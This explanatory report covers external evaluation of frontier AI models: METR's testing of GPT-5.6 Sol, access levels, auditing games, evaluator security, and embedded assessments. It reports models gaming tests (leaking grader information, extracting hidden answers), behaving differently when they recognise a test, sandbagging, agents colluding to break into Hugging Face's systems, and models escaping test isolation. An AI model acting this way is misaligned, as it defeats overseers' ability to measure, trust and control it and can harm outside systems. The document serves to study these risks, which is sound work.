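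Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, at least as far as METR could detect. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
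|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three ways to score a run in which the model cheated is satisfactory. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. METR also said that the wording of the instructions may have affected how often the model cheated.

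METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is reasonable, but METR's own evidence did not settle the question.

METR had the same problem with GPT-5.4 as with Sol. Human review of apparent successes lowered its estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

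Cheating can also cause problems outside the test. When the AI Security Institute gave Sol an impossible task, the model used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an external service, which set off a security alert.

### From the draft to the system card

The developer usually sees a draft of the evaluator's report. OpenAI checks drafts for accuracy and for confidential information. This review can catch mistakes, since the developer may know that a setting was wrong or a tool was unavailable. The developer can also use it to argue for gentler wording, and readers cannot tell whether this happened unless the evaluator discloses what changed.

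The developer, not the evaluator, decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation before the company decides. The trade publication R&D World reported that OpenAI released Sol to "trusted partners" on 26 June, the day METR published its findings. General release followed on 9 July. OpenAI said it phased the release partly because the model was more capable and partly because benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

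In every round of testing before launch, the AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many hacking requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, but the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The system card discloses this, so readers can see that OpenAI released the model without having solved the general problem.

OpenAI was less informative about METR's work. In its summary, OpenAI links to the full report, mentions the "unusually high" rate of cheating and acknowledges that the time-horizon result was not robust. But it leaves out all three estimates and METR's warning about OpenAI's legal power over the report. It also adds its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. In the same system card, OpenAI gives full counts for Irregular's tests, including 19 successes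 on 197 challenges.

METR also confirmed less of OpenAI's risk assessment than a reader might think. OpenAI's safety framework has two thresholds for a model's ability to speed up AI research, High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below High. METR made only the weaker claim that it did not believe Sol had reached Critical.

### When a model recognises a test

A good result means less if the model recognised the test. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluators should allow for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. A model with harmful aims might work out that bad behaviour would delay its release, and behave well until then. If it recognised every test, even 300 runs without misbehaviour would not establish an upper limit on how often it would misbehave in real use. A model can also act carelessly because it wrongly believes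 that its situation is not real.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and decreased when they added it. This matters more than how many models suspect they are being tested, because a model could notice a test and still behave the same way.

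Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but it may have recognised the test. Its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in the control condition.

In Apollo Research's tests of Sol, the model mentioned a suspicion that it was being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo Research cautioned that the model might have become less aware of tests or just less open about its awareness. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reported that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it.

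One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it and has the new model write the final reply. In these simulations, Sol rarely reasoned about being graded. But outside evaluators cannot copy this method without the developer's user data. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access to models, including white-box access, to address the problem.

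METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly. If OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing its mistakes, METR reasoned, it would probably also catch more serious tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. This is weak reassurance, because a company that catches clumsy deception may still miss careful deception. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. It concluded that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

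### What testing the final checkpoint misses

Even a perfect test of the final checkpoint would come too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives three examples. Someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist. An employee could misuse an unreleased model. The model could also sabotage research or try to copy its weights elsewhere, during training or while staff use it for their own work. METR still considers pre-release tests necessary because they can prevent harm by customers. However, a company may have used a model internally before those tests begin.

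In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own during safety testing. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. The outcome of such an incident also depends on the company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to a warning, and an evaluator with only API access can observe neither.

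Evaluators could test more often. The AI Security Institute suggests testing when a model in training overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after major changes, such as new tools or further training for a particular field. This would catch some dangers sooner, but it would take more of the evaluators' time, and results from an early checkpoint might not apply to the next one.

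METR has tried assessing companies instead of individual releases. In February and March 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about their use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR considers such periodic assessments much more promising for risks from misalignment than tests of one model at release.

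Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs as well. It acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders can learn, but argues that an evaluator who works with several developers can become expert at detecting deceptive models, a skill that no single developer needs for its products. Apollo will soon be able to test this argument. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, assessing models during training, testing and internal use.

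## How much access does an evaluator need?

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol by sending it requests and reading the reasoning and answers that came back. Evaluators call this black-box access. With white-box access, an evaluator can also inspect and alter the model's weights and its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. Grey-box access lies between the two. For example, a developer might let the evaluator fine-tune the model on new data, or see its log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that grey-box and white-box access was highly limited and depended on the developer's discretion.

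*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes how different tests need different depths of access. Red teaming needs only black-box access. An evaluator looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, may need gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Tracing how groups of neurons produce a particular answer requires even more access.

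### What else evaluators ask for

To test a model with its safeguards off, evaluators ask for a version without safety training and the ability to switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that request limits on a commercial version can also keep evaluators from doing enough runs for a reliable result. Evaluators also want the raw chain of thought because it can show whether a model failed at a task or declined to do it.

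Other requests concern the company's records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to training data, source code, documents and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box" access. Training data gives clues to what a model may have learned, and the internal test results let an evaluator concentrate on what the developer did not test. Even the developer's fine-tuning settings are useful, because finding good ones can take weeks or months.

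Evaluators need enough time to use their access. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they find mostly obvious problems. They also need computing power, especially for long agent runs.

### The three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. They based these on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and matched them to the wording of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

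| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, including earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training, the chain of thought, and filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
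| Information | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, statements about internal tests | Settings of the deployed model, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules for employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
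| What an evaluator can find | Obvious weaknesses | Abilities that fine-tuning brings out, weak points in particular safeguards | Hidden behaviour that questions miss, deliberate underperformance, errors in the developer's reported results |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

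AL1 requires more than the label "minimal" suggests. The one-week evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been too short to meet it. Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

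The levels give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary they had lacked. But Charnock and colleagues defined the levels largely by what developers had already granted, and did not measure how much more evaluators find at each level. A developer that meets AL2 has matched the best past practice, but that may still be too little access for an evaluator to find a particular danger.

### The case against relying on black-box tests

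A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues cite research in which ordinary tests missed jailbreaks and backdoors. They add that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but, without further assumptions, cannot prove that there are none. The upper bounds on failure rates that evaluators calculate from runs without failures also depend on such assumptions.

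Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which changes to an input would bring the model closer to a harmful answer. Without them, attackers often work indirectly. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used an open model's gradients to write a jailbreak, then found that it also worked on the closed models. White-box evaluators can also alter the model's activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text. If they can fine-tune the model, they can check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it, since fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training.

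White-box access might also provide evidence that a model doesn't have a particular flaw. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. A black-box evaluator can compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but only on the questions tried. A white-box evaluator can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, Casper and colleagues argue, the model is much less likely to pander in this way. This is better evidence than a set of answers that show no pandering, although a different classifier might still succeed.

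Some objections to black-box access apply only when that access is poor. One is that an evaluator cannot test a model separately from its filters. A developer can solve that by letting the evaluator switch the filters off, without revealing anything about the model's internals.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice, it works for any type of model, and it carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' paper, since a minimum need not be sufficient. But Casper and colleagues mainly show that deeper access allows more kinds of test, and they leave open how many more problems an auditor would find.

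### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this with what they called an auditing game. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to discover it by questioning the model, studying its internals and searching its training data.

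| Teams | Access | Found the hidden objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Weights and training data | Yes |
| One | API only | No |

The game's result supports outside-the-box access at least as much as white-box access, for which it is often cited as evidence. The team that failed had only API access, so it lacked the training data as well as the weights. According to Google DeepMind's account, success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The experiment was also very small. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team.

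In a follow-up, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single auditing team had to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. Black-box access was not enough. Several white-box methods looked promising, but only in analysis after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

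Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess it. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

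With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied fragments of plain text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest versions to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on versions with the stronger training against confession. For the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

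One reason was that the agent often failed to use what the tools revealed. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. White-box tools can also mislead. One meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases planted in models, and the tools' effect varied with the type of bias. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but one lowered its score for finding age bias by 0.21.

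These results weaken the claim that white-box access is always better, but they do not show that evaluators never need it. The agent in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. The agent also had no access to the training data, which seems to have mattered most in 2025. The finding about black-box tools may be the most practical for developers, because they could let evaluators send raw text without the chat format, which an ordinary chat window does not allow, and still not expose the model's weights or activations.

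### Can more queries make up for less access?

An evaluator who cannot see inside a model might do as well by asking it more questions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when this works. They describe an auditor's resources as

*r* = (*ℓ*, *n*, *p*)

where *ℓ* is the level of access, *n* is the number of queries and *p* is computing power. The access levels start with the model's output alone, then add its raw scores or log-probabilities, and then its hidden layers one by one, from the output end towards the input. (Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output.)

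A small neural network called a probe plays the part of the auditor, and *p* is the number of adjustable parameters it has. The probe *h* takes the information *S* that the auditor can see and produces an estimate, *h*(*S*), of the true answer. The researchers train it on examples with known answers and score it on new ones. They can repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score at each combination of resources:

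*P*(*r*) = the best score of any probe design that uses only the resources *r*

A design nobody tried might do better, so *P*(*r*) is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with those resources.

A level curve connects all the combinations of access and queries that have the same *P*(*r*). If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries, and the curve shows how many more. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, extra access does not improve the audit.

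Goyal and colleagues applied this method to three tasks:

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How large is the gap between two groups in the average prediction? | Does the reported response belong to this input, or did the developer swap in another? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
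| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, the gap between the two groups can range from 0 to 1, and the score is the average error in estimating it. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. The benefit of a larger probe is harder to interpret because the probe had to learn a method from examples, while a human auditor could average the predictions for each group and subtract one average from the other,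 which takes almost no computing power.

The other two tasks are scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer replaced the model's response with its response to a similar input that led to the opposite prediction. An auditor who saw only the predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or probe size. Adding access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power. The last hidden layer then added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, so even full access brought the average only to about 0.69. Queries beyond about 100 per model made little difference, and larger probes rarely helped.

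For the third task, the language models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and got wrong a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the statement and the reply but not the instructions. Access and data could partly replace each other here, as these average scores show:

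| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. How well more transcripts substituted for access also depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. More data could fully make up for the missing layers only for Mistral.

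The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as falsely denying any knowledge of a harmful subject. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the scores for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. When the probe had access to hidden layers, more transcripts usually made these results slightly worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds of lies. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, rather than lying in general. The poor results on new kinds of lies are probably the most important finding of the three tasks for evaluators, who cannot know in advance what form a frontier model's deception will take.

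The experiments have other limits as a guide to frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tasks take five inputs and have three hidden layers, so their exchange rates may not hold for a model with billions of parameters. For the fairness task, the simulated auditor had the advantage of learning from 1,155 models whose true gaps the researchers had measured, whereas an evaluator of a frontier model has only one model and doesn't know its true gap. In other ways the simulated auditor was weaker than a real one, because it could not choose its next question based on the last answer, fine-tune the model or read the training data.

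"Compute" in these experiments also means only the size of the probe, not the number of tokens an evaluator can use to run the model. The finding that compute helped little with lies therefore does not contradict the AI Security Institute's result that a larger token limit greatly improved a model's hacking. The plotted level curves use the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes every combination look somewhat better than an auditor should expect.

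Charnock and colleagues argue that types of access do not seem to substitute for one another, since a backdoor can be very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. The results of the manipulation task support this, but the lie task is an exception. Until someone repeats such experiments on frontier models with capable auditors, a developer who refuses white-box access cannot assume that allowing more queries is an equal substitute. Some tests do not need white-box access, however, so evaluators have no need to demand it for every test.

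### The developers' objections

Developers worry about what outsiders might take or lose. In 2023, for example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. It covers theft of the model, loss of the trade secrets needed to build a similar one, tampering, and attacks on safeguards, as well as more ordinary failures such as stolen passwords, exposed files and accounts that stay open after the work ends.

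The paper rates each risk as low, medium or high for different types of access. These are the high ratings for four of them:

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's responses | Bypassing safeguards |
| The model's internals, to read | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, to change | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that continues too long |
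| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's capabilities, accidental exposure |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk, and that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most. They call their risk ratings indicative, and many of their examples do not involve evaluators. The ratings are more useful for choosing precautions than for estimating how often an evaluation would lead to a leak.

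Privacy is another objection to deeper access. Goyal and colleagues note that such access can expose personal information, but that researchers have also extracted training data through ordinary APIs, so refusing white-box access does not remove this risk. The problem is greatest when evaluators want to replay customers' real conversations, as OpenAI does in its own tests.

Developers also have less public-spirited reasons to refuse. Casper and colleagues point out that deeper access could reveal weak performance or poor risk management, which could harm a company's reputation or create legal liability. Outsiders cannot easily tell which concern motivates a refusal. One way to find out is to offer the developer an arrangement that addresses the security problem.

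### Ways to make access safer

Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run white-box tests through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This access needs careful design because some combinations of internal data would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights. They also suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Under another proposal, the evaluator develops a test on a mock model and the developer then runs it on the real one.

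Evaluators could also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends its more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but said it was not currently feasible. By autumn 2026, developers had begun to give a few evaluators access similar to what employees have.

Contracts can require evaluators to keep information confidential, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than evaluators, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, logs of what evaluators do, and systems that prevent anyone from exporting data. These measures all take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may lack people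 with the right experience. They suggest adopting common standards to shorten negotiations and assigning one employee to coordinate each evaluation.

Evaluators also have to protect the information they receive. METR sorts it into six confidentiality levels. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on that evaluation can see what the model writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even saying that METR does not have access to a model can reveal something.

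These rules did not prevent two security incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) described. In March, attackers found an application that a researcher had put on a personal server. A flaw in its AI-written code had switched off the login check. The attackers asked an AI agent on the server for its API key and used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, and there was no way to set a spending limit on the key. METR did not notice the theft sooner because it was accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive information.

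The second incident came closer to the secrets developers worry about. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. METR had accidentally left a database of unpublished evaluation data open to searches, and the database included some output from sensitive models by mistake. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never found it. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

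The two incidents support the developers' concern that even an evaluator with strict rules can be a weak point. They also support separating information by sensitivity, since the March attackers got into one researcher's server and found nothing secret. METR's openness about the incidents helps other evaluators, who face the same attackers and often have fewer staff.

Evaluators can also put people outside the AI industry at risk. In the summer of 2026, models with reduced safeguards went beyond the limits of hacking tests run by outside evaluators. OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two of its testing partners. The AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access, while at Irregular a configuration error had left a test connected to the internet when it was meant to be isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's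 models gained unauthorised access to real systems because of a similar error in a third party's test environment.

None of these tests required access to the model's internals. The danger came from combining a capable model, weak safeguards and an internet connection, which can happen even at AL1. A developer that limits evaluators to black-box access may therefore protect its trade secrets without making the tests safe for anyone else. OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside tests, and of what it expects from evaluators on isolation, passwords and monitoring.

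## What changes when evaluators work inside the developer?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, most of the evidence about why they did it was in OpenAI's records, which an evaluator with only API access could not have read. That summer, OpenAI let three outsiders examine some of those records at its offices. By the end of October, Anthropic had given six METR employees ongoing placements inside the company.

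### The Hugging Face inquiry

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that they planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for their analysis.

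The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

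OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said related behaviour began in training in May and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Because the agreed questions are mostly about the agents' behaviour and several of the excluded ones concern OpenAI's conduct, a reader can learn a good deal from the inquiry about the models but very little about whether the company handled them responsibly.

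The investigators also had less access than METR thinks a full inquiry needs. The table compares the access they had at OpenAI with METR's list of requirements, which The Decoder reported.

| What METR wants for a full inquiry | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
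| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
| Experiments that remove some training data, for an even more thorough inquiry | Outside the agreed questions |

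OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the unreleased model either. The investigators could not search the company's infrastructure for data, so they had to ask for what they wanted.

The return visits gave the investigators much more data. At first, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had communicated with one another. To check whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Investigators could in principle do this remotely, but it helped to talk to the people who had assembled the data.

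The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They were less sure of their account of the agents' motives, because the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running Sol, one of the models under investigation. Sol produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

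### From one inquiry to a general proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such access routine. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage.

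In the first step of the essay's three-step plan, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The next two steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. The evaluators come first because a promise to slow down means little if nobody outside the company can check it. They would verify that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and called on governments to require it of other developers.

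Other chief executives responded quickly. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. General support does not oblige a company to admit evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who called for embedding.

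OpenAI published its principles for third-party assessments on 22 September. They depend on two definitions, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it must state the uncertainties and the remaining risk.

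OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, from training to public release. They would judge whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception or getting around restrictions. Other assessors would test the safeguards with grey-box access. The company would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them. Such a delay is ordinary practice for a security hole that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a released model is more dangerous than the company had stated.

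### METR's place at Anthropic

METR had already tried a small version of this arrangement. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

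The larger arrangement began in October. Anthropic gave the six METR evaluators company equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month earlier, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company had said it intended to give embedded evaluators access to processes, systems and data comparable to those available to its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company itself does.

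The comparison with risk assessment teams also suggests that METR's staff cannot open files that those teams cannot open. Anthropic can also require METR to remove some sensitive information before publishing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's first major report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

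*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that a developer can give evaluators deep access to a sensitive system more safely when they work in the company's building, on the company's machines, than when it sends them files or opens a remote connection. Evaluators who already know the systems can also start work sooner after an incident. But people in an office overhear and see things unrelated to their work. The paper's remedies include separating evaluators from other operations, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor.

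The paper recommends several terms that would make it harder for a developer to quietly restrict this access. The developer should give evaluators any information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason. Evaluators should work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every three months, and be able to take serious concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

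### The open letter's five conditions

On 18 September, about four weeks before Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR's team access, the AI Evaluator Forum published minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. In summary, the signatories want:

1. Independent evaluators, who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
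2. Several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, free to say where they disagree.
3. Openness about methods, findings, access and terms. Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers, and any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
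5. Access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Developers may withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, hold quite different views about which dangers of AI matter most. They include Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League; Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project; Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency; and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. Their agreement suggests that the conditions don't depend on one theory of AI risk. But some work for organisations that developers might embed and that would benefit if the conditions became standard, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce.

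The third and fourth conditions are the most demanding, because an evaluator with guaranteed funding and direct access to the board can cause trouble that managers cannot easily stop. A developer can hire a second evaluator or issue more laptops without giving up any control. Anthropic's arrangement matches the letter most closely on the fifth condition and less closely on redaction, since METR reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment.

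### Testing one safety claim

Access still leaves open what evaluators should do with it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and that the evaluator try to verify or refute each one. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this idea to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

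- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

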